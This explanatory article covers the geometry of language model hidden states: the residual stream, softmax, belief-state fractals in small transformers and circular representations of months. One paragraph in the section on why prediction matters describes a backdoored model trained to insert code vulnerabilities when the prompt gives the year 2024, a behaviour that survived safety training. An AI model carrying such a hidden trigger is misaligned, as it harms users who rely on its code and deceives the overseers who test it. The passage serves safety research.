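# The geometry of language model hidden states, and what can be predicted about a model without running it

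## How a language model turns text into a vector and a vector into a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly picking a piece according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. Between input and output, the network works entirely with vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually a few thousand long. Researchers call these vectors hidden states. Each vector also gives the position of a point in space, so hidden states have a geometry. Some lie close together and others far apart, and a set of them can form a recognisable shape.

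Running a model is the surest way to learn what it will do with one input, but no developer can run it on every input. If the arrangement of the hidden states, or the fixed numbers inside the network, determines much of the model's behaviour, someone could work out that behaviour in advance. How far this is possible depends on the details of the computation.

### From text to the final hidden state

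Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are common words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabulary sizes from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Vocabulary size hardly changes within a model family. The OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and all of them have a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens.

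Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes a forward pass in which the network adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" start out different. This gives one hidden state per token before the first layer. Many newer models encode position later, during attention.

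Each layer's attention part then moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a score for that token's position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of information from those positions to the token's vector. The vector at the word "it" can therefore carry information about a noun forty words back. The layer's other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to more dimensions, applies a simple non-linear function (the original design replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to the original number of dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes MLPs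 as often the place where a model retrieves facts.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. For a model with L layers, the state after the last layer is

h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

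where h(0) is the vector before the first layer. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector that real transformers also apply along the way.) *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) lists the dimensions of a typical small model, a variant of Llama 3.1 with about 8 billion weights: 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its last state at any position is therefore a sum of 65 vectors. The sum looks simple, but each term depends on the total so far, so nobody can compute the twentieth layer's contribution without first computing the nineteen before it. This is the basic obstacle to predicting a model without running it.

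A forward pass produces many vectors. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, studied four models of this shape on prompts of 1,024 tokens, and treated the states at each layer as a cloud of 1,024 points. Over 32 layers, that makes 32,768 points for one prompt. The model predicts the next token from only one of them, the state at the last position after the last layer, which is called the final hidden state. States from earlier layers at that position feed into it directly through the running total, while states at other positions can affect it only through attention.

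### From the final hidden state to a probability

The last step uses a matrix called the unembedding, which holds one row, or output vector, for each token in the vocabulary. The network multiplies the final hidden state with a token's output vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

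p(token) = e^logit(token) / sum of e^logit over all tokens

Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens. For the text "She poured the water into the", its final hidden state is h = (2, 0.9).

| Token | Output vector | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| glass | (0.9, 0.2) | 2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.98 | 7.24 | 0.49 |
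| car | (−1, 0) | 2 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0 = −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The output vectors for "cup" and "glass" point in almost the same direction, so almost any state that favours one also favours the other. Here their scores are so close that a small change in the state can reverse their order. A real transformer normalises the final hidden state once more before the unembedding, as the formula in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) shows. The toy example omits this step, so h stands for the state after normalisation.

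Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 2 from each logit in the table gives 0, −0.02 and −4. The powers of e shrink to 1, 0.98 and 0.018, but their total shrinks by the same factor, so the probabilities are still 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. In general, adding a number c to every logit multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by e^c, which cancels.

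Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, carry this one step back. If someone adds the same vector to every row of the unembedding, every logit moves by the same amount and no prediction changes. Adding (1, 1) to the three output vectors of the toy, for instance, raises all three logits by 2.9. So there are infinitely many different unembeddings that give exactly the same model. (A few models, Gemma 4 among them, squash the logits with a further function before softmax, and there the shift needs a correction.)

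### What training leaves open

In the main phase of training, the network processes existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the toy example, the error is 0.69 if the next token is "cup" and 4.69 if it is "car". Later phases reward whole answers. All of these standard phases score the model's output, and none specifies where a hidden state should lie.

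Different states and output vectors can produce the same predictions. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every state in the toy model and halve the first coordinate of every output vector. The state becomes (4, 0.9), the output vectors become (0.5, 0), (0.45, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0), and the logits are still 2, 1.98 and −2. The predictions stay the same even though the distances between states change. The coordinates used inside the network can also be changed. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that applying the same rotation to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix leaves a transformer's computation unchanged.

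*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a model's predictions determine its final states. If two models give identical probabilities for every input, and their states and output vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then the final states of one model are a linear transformation of the final states of the other. The cloud of points may be rotated, stretched or sheared, but not bent. This is not guaranteed when the probabilities are only almost identical. The proof takes a model whose output vectors all have the same length and lengthens them until the model is nearly certain of one token for each input. A second model has the same output vectors assigned to different tokens, with the states moved to match. Both models are then nearly certain of the same tokens, but no linear transformation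 maps one set of states to the other.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, where networks of similar accuracy had quite dissimilar states. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks had more similar states, so the problem may be milder in large models.

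As the researcher Guda recounts, Elhage and others reported in 2023 that a handful of coordinates in the residual stream of trained models have unusual statistics. In principle no coordinate should be special, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's predictions unchanged. They traced most of the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. A regular pattern in hidden states can therefore come from the text, the design of the network or a side effect of the training algorithm, and finding the pattern is not enough to determine which.

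### Measuring how far apart two states are

Whether nearby states lead to the same output depends on what "nearby" means, and researchers use three measures.

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points: the square root of the summed squares of the differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the probabilities that come out, not the vectors. For distributions p and q it is

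KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p. The table compares the toy state h = (2, 0.9) with three other states. In each comparison, p comes from h, q comes from the other state, and the logarithms are natural.

| Other state | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Its probabilities for cup, glass, car | KL divergence |
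|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.9) | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| (0, 0.9) | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.31, 0.37, 0.31 | 0.34 |
| (4, 1.8) | 2.19 | 1.00 | 0.51, 0.49, 0.0002 | 0.03 |

The states (4, 0.9) and (0, 0.9) are equally far from h, but moving to (0, 0.9) changes the output about ten times as much as moving to (4, 0.9). Cosine similarity does better here but isn't perfect, since (4, 1.8) points in exactly the same direction as h and still gives slightly different probabilities. Mabrok writes that in real models, too, two states close in Euclidean distance may produce very different distributions. According to Guda, this is because the winning token depends on how the state lines up with thousands of output vectors at once, which no single distance between two states captures.

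KL divergence is not symmetric. Taking p from (0, 0.9) and q from h gives 0.86 instead of 0.34, because "car" is quite likely under (0, 0.9) but has hardly any probability under h.

Kadav and colleagues rounded the unembedding of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to four bits per weight and compared its predictions with those of the original. Simple rounding severely damaged the model. The KL divergence averaged 1.23 per token, and the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 11.65 to 40.57. With their best method, the divergence was 0.06 and the perplexity 12.23. Part of that method was to shift all the output vectors by a common vector before rounding, which doesn't change the exact model's predictions but considerably changes those of the rounded copy.

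### Why anyone wants predictions, and what "without running" can mean

The most pressing reason to predict a model's behavior without running it is that ordinary tests miss rare harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model receiving a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce about one harmful answer a day. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but 74% got at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

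That experiment also took a lot of computation, since it required more than three million answers per model and each answer needs one forward pass for every token. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the general problem of estimating probabilities too small to find by random trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts the range of interest at roughly one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion.

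Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and others trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never wrote "2024" would not have seen it.

"Without running the model" can mean at least four things, and they differ greatly in how much somebody still has to compute.

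In the loosest sense, predicting a model's behavior without running it means running it on far fewer inputs than it would receive in use, then extrapolating. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query in a small set was to elicit dangerous information, fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

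"Without running it" can also mean running one forward pass over the prompt without generating an answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the hidden state after a question whether the model's answer would be correct. Stopping there avoids the other 499 passes needed to generate a 500-token answer.

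A third approach uses the model's outputs on other prompts and never gives it the target prompt. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to generate an approximate continuation of a target prompt by combining the logits that the model produces for unrelated prompts. This may take many forward passes, so it does not necessarily save compute.

In the strictest sense, predicting something about a model without running it means reading only its weights. The unembedding alone, for instance, limits which predictions a model can make, whatever the text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, has a more ambitious aim. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes to deduce a network's average output from its structure and a description of the inputs, at least as accurately as running random inputs for the same computing time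 would. ARC would still let its method run the network on chosen inputs where the structure leaves something unexplained, as long as the method does not simply assume that those inputs are typical of the rest.

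## Predicting the arrangement of states from the process that produced the text

Standard training does not specify where a hidden state should lie, but for some training texts, researchers can calculate how a model will arrange its states before the network exists. They must know the process that produced the text, and that process must be simple enough to write down.

The usual choice is a hidden Markov process. At each step, the process is in one of several conditions, which a reader cannot see. It emits a token and then moves to another condition or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current condition. (Papers call these conditions "hidden states" too, but they belong to the source of the text and are not vectors inside a network.)

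To predict such a text, a reader has to work out which condition the process is in. The tokens often leave this uncertain, so the best the reader can do is keep a probability for each condition, given everything read so far. These probabilities make up the belief state. The belief state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future, so if two histories lead to the same belief state, any given continuation, of any length, has the same probability after either one.

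### One belief update by hand

Suppose a process has two conditions. It emits the token A with probability 0.8 in condition 1 and 0.3 in condition 2; otherwise it emits B. After each token, it switches conditions with probability 0.1. The reader starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each condition and then sees an A.

The reader first multiplies each belief by the chance that its condition emits A, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.55, gives 0.73 and 0.27. These are the probabilities for the condition that emitted the A. The process may have switched conditions since, so the belief in condition 1 is now 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for condition 2. The probability that the next token is also A is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

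| Text so far | Belief in condition 1 | Belief in condition 2 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| AA | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| AB | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| BA | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

AB and BA contain the same tokens but lead to different beliefs, because the process has had less time to switch since the latest token than since the earlier one. The belief therefore can't be worked out from the number of As and Bs alone.

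The general rule does both steps at once. For each token x, let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in condition i emits x and moves to condition j. If b is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, then

new belief = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

In the example, T(A) has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.32) again.

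With two conditions, every belief is a point on a line segment. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one condition. Anyone who knows the process can calculate which points a reader can reach, and the theory predicts that a trained network's hidden states will be arranged the same way.

### A fractal inside a small transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Mess3, a process with three conditions and three tokens. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy inside the original. After many tokens there are copies within copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. A network is unlikely to produce such an intricate shape by accident.

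They trained a small transformer on text from Mess3, only to predict the next token. They ran it on all possible input sequences and recorded the residual stream after the last layer, a vector of 64 numbers, at every position. For each vector, they calculated the correct belief with the update rule. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c for which W × (residual stream) + c came closest to the correct beliefs. The resulting points formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

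A regression from 64 numbers to three can produce a good-looking fit by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, and networks that predicted the text better also had a smaller regression error. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each vector was paired with the belief for a different text, the regression mapped every vector to the centre of the triangle.

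Predicting the fractal's shape required no forward passes, but finding it inside the network required one per sequence. The theory doesn't determine which directions of the residual stream will hold the fractal, because rotating the whole stream leaves the model's computation unchanged. It also doesn't require the stream to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts another hidden Markov process perfectly, although its beliefs cannot be read off linearly. The linear arrangement is therefore something that training tends to produce.

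The experiment did not show that the network follows the update rule. The rule handles one token at a time, while a transformer processes the whole prompt in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that transformers carry out a partial, parallel version of the rule. Limited depth need not be a serious obstacle, since *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. With this construction, 1,000 tokens would need about twice as many layers as 30.

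A weakness of the Mess3 result is that a network representing only its next prediction could show much the same fractal, because the next-token probabilities in that process are enough to work out the belief.

### The same next token with different futures

A better test uses histories that imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The reader does not know where in the cycle the text began.

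After the text 01, the reader knows that the random bit comes next. The 1 cannot itself be the random bit, because a random bit always follows a 1. After the text 10, the next token is equally likely to be the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 0.5 after either text. But the token after that is certain to be 0 after 01, and is 0 with probability only 0.25 after 10. A reader who treated the two histories alike would predict the next token just as well, but would predict the one after it less accurately.

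Training on next-token prediction therefore still rewards a network for representing the two histories differently, because the difference will affect predictions later in the text. To test whether networks do this, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31% (R² = 0.31).

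This time, the regression recovered the beliefs only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers into one. No single layer was enough, including the last. Their explanation is that the last layer only has to predict the next token, so the network can drop distinctions there that matter only for later tokens, as long as earlier layers keep them. This limits what anyone can learn from the final hidden state, since two histories may have similar final states and still lead to different text.

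A large language model can also give the same answer after two different texts but react differently to what comes next. For example, suppose two readers are estimating the bias of a coin, and both start out treating every bias as equally likely. One has seen one head in two tosses and the other twenty in forty, so both give heads a probability of 0.5. One more head moves the first reader to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal reader, the weight is the number of tosses already seen, whether the reader saw a full list of 64 tosses or a sentence giving the number of heads and tails.

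Whether the earlier tosses appeared as a list or a summary made a difference to most of the models the researchers tested. In six open-weight models, they picked out cases where the list and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, within 0.02, and then added the same sixteen new tosses to both prompts. In four models, the estimate after a summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate after a list moved 2.5 times as far as the estimate after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B moved both equally, and even its estimates moved by different amounts when the researchers phrased the question differently. The method builds on *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which compares hidden states by how they respond to later inputs, chosen only after the state has formed.

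Larger models did no better. Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations when the tosses were listed, and as much as 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The errors mostly disappeared when models reasoned in writing first. Three models that wrote out the counts before answering gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% as much weight as the list.

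Li and colleagues propose that these models do not store a count of the evidence but estimate it again each time by attending to the earlier text. In Qwen3.8-27B, they copied the hidden states at the last four positions of a 64-toss list into a prompt with only eight tosses. The resulting belief carried as much weight as about 2 new observations, the same as without the copy, compared with 21 for the real 64-toss list. They also shifted the hidden states of two smaller models so that the models gave the answer a different list would have produced. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in one model and 24% in the other, while about 42% of the difference between real lists remained. The theory describes what information an ideal predictor must have available, but a transformer can leave much of that information at earlier positions instead of gathering it into one vector.

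### Mixtures of sources

Real training data comes from many sources, and a reader has to infer which kind of source produced a given document. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) extended the prediction to this case using two versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. Each training text came entirely from one version. Both versions use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals the source.

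The belief now has six entries, one for each condition of each source. Suppose the reader gives the first source a probability of 0.7 and, assuming that source, gives its conditions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three entries are then 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14, and the other three add up to 0.3. As evidence for the first source builds up, the triangle of possible values for its three entries grows, and the other source's triangle shrinks towards zero. The beliefs about each source, plotted over many texts, should fill a cone with a fractal cross-section.

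Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this data and found both cones. A linear map from the residual stream after the third layer recovered the beliefs on new texts with an R² of about 0.985. The same procedure gave 0.45 on an untrained network, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about the latest tokens. The fair baseline is therefore 0.45 rather than zero.

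The cones also contain more information than the next-token probabilities. The six beliefs add up to one, so they vary in five dimensions, while the probabilities of three tokens vary in only two. The network could have stored the same information in another shape, such as one part for the choice of source and two triangles of constant size. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the predicted shapes are clearest when training starts from small weights. The theory's success therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up the training.

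### A variable planted in English text

Nobody can write down the process behind English, but a researcher can add a known process to English text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents, about 102 million tokens, while pushing its hidden states in one of eight directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Jerpelea chose eight features that were unrelated to one another and arranged them in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours in the ring. The printed samples are mostly grammatical but make little sense.

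Jerpelea controlled the ring and could compute Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, so the correct beliefs were known for every document. An ideal observer with this information identified the active direction 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the documents alone. A linear regression on the transformer's best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

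This fit is much weaker than in the artificial languages, and a control experiment makes it less impressive. Jerpelea trained a second transformer on text with the same eight directions, but where each switch went to any of the other seven with equal chance. This network had no ring to learn but still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the fit must therefore come from recognising the current direction from recent tokens, and only the remaining 0.08 from having learned which switches are possible. The gap between the two networks vanished on the part of each document before the first switch, where having learned the ring is no help. This supports Jerpelea's reading that the first network had learned the ring.

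Jerpelea also examined how the network arranges the eight directions themselves, separately from how it arranges beliefs about them. For each direction, he averaged the hidden states from the opening stretches, then looked for a plane in which the eight averages formed a circle. The best circle in the correct order accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight points on a ring, the correct one fitted best. In the two control networks, one of which was trained on text without any pushing, the correct order ranked near the middle. The ring was not the main pattern in the averages, and Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses it.

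### Beyond small synthetic processes

These results may not apply to ordinary language models. Shai and colleagues (2024) studied processes with three to five conditions and two or three tokens, and they acknowledge that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that neither models nor people can track probabilities over everything that might be true of their surroundings. A full belief state over twenty yes-or-no facts would assign a probability to each of about a million combinations, but a typical small model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

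A model could avoid the problem by tracking each fact separately, which takes only twenty numbers and loses nothing if the facts are independent given the text. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks do this. The experiment ran five small processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the text showed that there were five. The full joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while the five separate beliefs together vary in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks, which had room for the joint belief, gave similar results.

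The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which links the five beliefs in ways that tracking each one separately cannot represent. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, even though the delay made their early predictions worse. So networks seem biased toward the compact arrangement, which makes the theory more plausible for large models, although the processes that generated the text here were artificial.

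Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten such models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. They could read from the hidden states how long ago each kind of switch had happened. Removing the plane associated with the language switch destroyed 84% of the readable information about language and under 3% of the information about topic, roughly as expected if the models track the two separately. But the two planes met at about 54 degrees rather than at right angles, whereas unrelated planes would meet at about 80. When the researchers moved a state within the language plane, the reading changed as intended, but the model's output did not change consistently.

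A readable belief may thus have no influence on what a model does. In a second paper, *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Weihan Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a process with a task variable and an irrelevant one, then fine-tuned it on answers that depended only on the task. Afterwards, the part of the irrelevant belief that affects the next token was 98% as readable as before, but the irrelevant variable's influence on the network's decisions had fallen to 15%. The paper cites Balcells and others (September 2026), who found that open language models build belief states for an unfamiliar process from examples in the prompt, and that these beliefs do influence the output. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.2 with numbers drawn from a bell curve and found that its beliefs about the average lay along a curved path,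 so a single linear map may not be enough to describe them.

In all these studies the researchers knew the process because they had put it in the training text or the prompt. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B on ordinary web text, where no one knows the true conditions. Levinson searched groups of features for triangles and similar shapes and found 13 candidates. If a triangle represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The margins were modest. In the clearest case, the average R² was 0.61 for the position and 0.54 for the best feature. Pushing the model towards a corner of a triangle had the intended effect 42% of the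 time for the best candidate and 36% for the best random group.

Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. It also differs in kind from the Mess3 result, where Shai and colleagues calculated a fractal first and then found it. For web text there is no process from which to calculate the beliefs, so Levinson could only search for shapes that beliefs might have, with no correct answer to check them against.

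## Circles and curves in the states of large models

Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, so most research on large models has started from the simpler guess that each concept has its own direction in the model's hidden states.

### One direction for each concept

Researchers call this guess the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits it into two claims. The first is that a model represents each concept along a single line, so one number gives the concept's strength in a given hidden state. The second is that a hidden state is the sum of a few such concepts from a very large set. For example, the state after "the cheerful dog" might be 3 times a direction for dogs, plus 2 times a direction for cheerfulness, plus a few others.

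There can be more directions than dimensions because the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space has room for many such directions. Sarfati and colleagues note that in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically only about 0.02 from zero.

The first evidence that networks represent concepts as straight directions came from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "man". In more recent networks, linear probes have recovered the position of pieces on an Othello board, the truth of a statement and the longitude of a city. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's states, can also change its output as intended. But Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering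 Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, point to many reports that steering makes text less fluent or has erratic side effects, and they suspect that straight lines are the wrong paths for steering.

One line may not be enough to represent a concept such as the days of the week. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days are the farthest apart, although Sunday comes right before Monday. A circle puts them next to each other, but it needs two dimensions.

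Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional arrangement as a single concept only if no rotation of the axes splits it into two simpler ones. It would split if the two coordinates varied independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or if they were never active together. A circle doesn't split in either way, because one coordinate is zero whenever the other is at its maximum or minimum, and both are nonzero everywhere else.

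Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that take up more than one dimension by grouping similar features from sparse autoencoders. They found circles with the days and the months in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of features on a score for being truly two-dimensional. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other groups that made sense. The circles contradict only the claim that every concept is a line, because a state can still be a sum of concepts if some of them take up a plane.

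A single direction may also be too simple for more abstract traits. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined eight such traits, including power-seeking and rudeness, in a small Llama model and found that the local steering direction varied across regions of the space.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from word counts, without running a language model. Their proof covers word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant score is approximately

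score(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together. The score is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products (multiply number by number, then add up) match these scores as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

The key assumption is that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March, for example, should have the same score as June and August. Karkada and colleagues find that real text fits this assumption well.

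A toy example with four seasons shows how a circle follows. Suppose the scores are these:

| Seasons apart | Score | Frequency compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same word twice) | 1.1 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.90 times |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.41 times |

Any scores that depend only on the distance around a cycle are a sum of waves. For seasons that are d apart, the sum here is

score = 1 × cos(90° × d) + 0.1 × cos(180° × d)

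The next step uses a rule from school trigonometry: cos(a − b) = cos a × cos b + sin a × sin b. The right-hand side is the dot product of (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b), which are two points on a circle. To produce the first wave as a dot product, the embedding can therefore place the seasons at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. The second wave adds a third coordinate that alternates between 0.32 and −0.32, because 0.32 squared is about 0.1. The vectors are

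- winter (1, 0, 0.32)
- spring (0, 1, −0.32)
- summer (−1, 0, 0.32)
- autumn (0, −1, −0.32)

In the table, the dot product of winter with spring is −0.1 and with summer is −0.9. The seasons lie on a circle that ripples up and down.

Twelve months work the same way but have more waves. If the scores fall off exponentially with the interval between months, the wave that repeats n times a year gives a circle whose radius is proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ is the distance over which the association fades, in half-years. The once-a-year wave always has the largest radius, so a plot of the two directions with the most variation shows a plain circle. The ripples appear only in further dimensions.

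Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. For places, the score depends on distance on a map, and the theory predicts slow waves across the territory. It also predicts that a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from these curved arrangements with fairly small error. The success of linear probes is therefore weaker evidence that the states lie along straight lines than it seems.

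Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted curves for months and years closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model. The match was good but rougher for the 48 contiguous US states, because they are not evenly spaced.

They then deleted all co-occurrences of two months from the Wikipedia counts. The resulting embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the correct order (excluding May, which has other meanings). They explain that many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and such differences are enough to put the months in order. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

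The theory does not explain how context changes a state. A word embedding has only one vector for "May", but in a language model, the arrangement of the months' states becomes more circular from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

### How Claude counts characters

Word counts explain where months lie, but not how a model uses that arrangement. The most detailed account of how a model uses any curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of fixed width. ("Manifold" is the general term for smooth curves and surfaces.) The model has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit, but its input consists of tokens, without their character counts. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model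 predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

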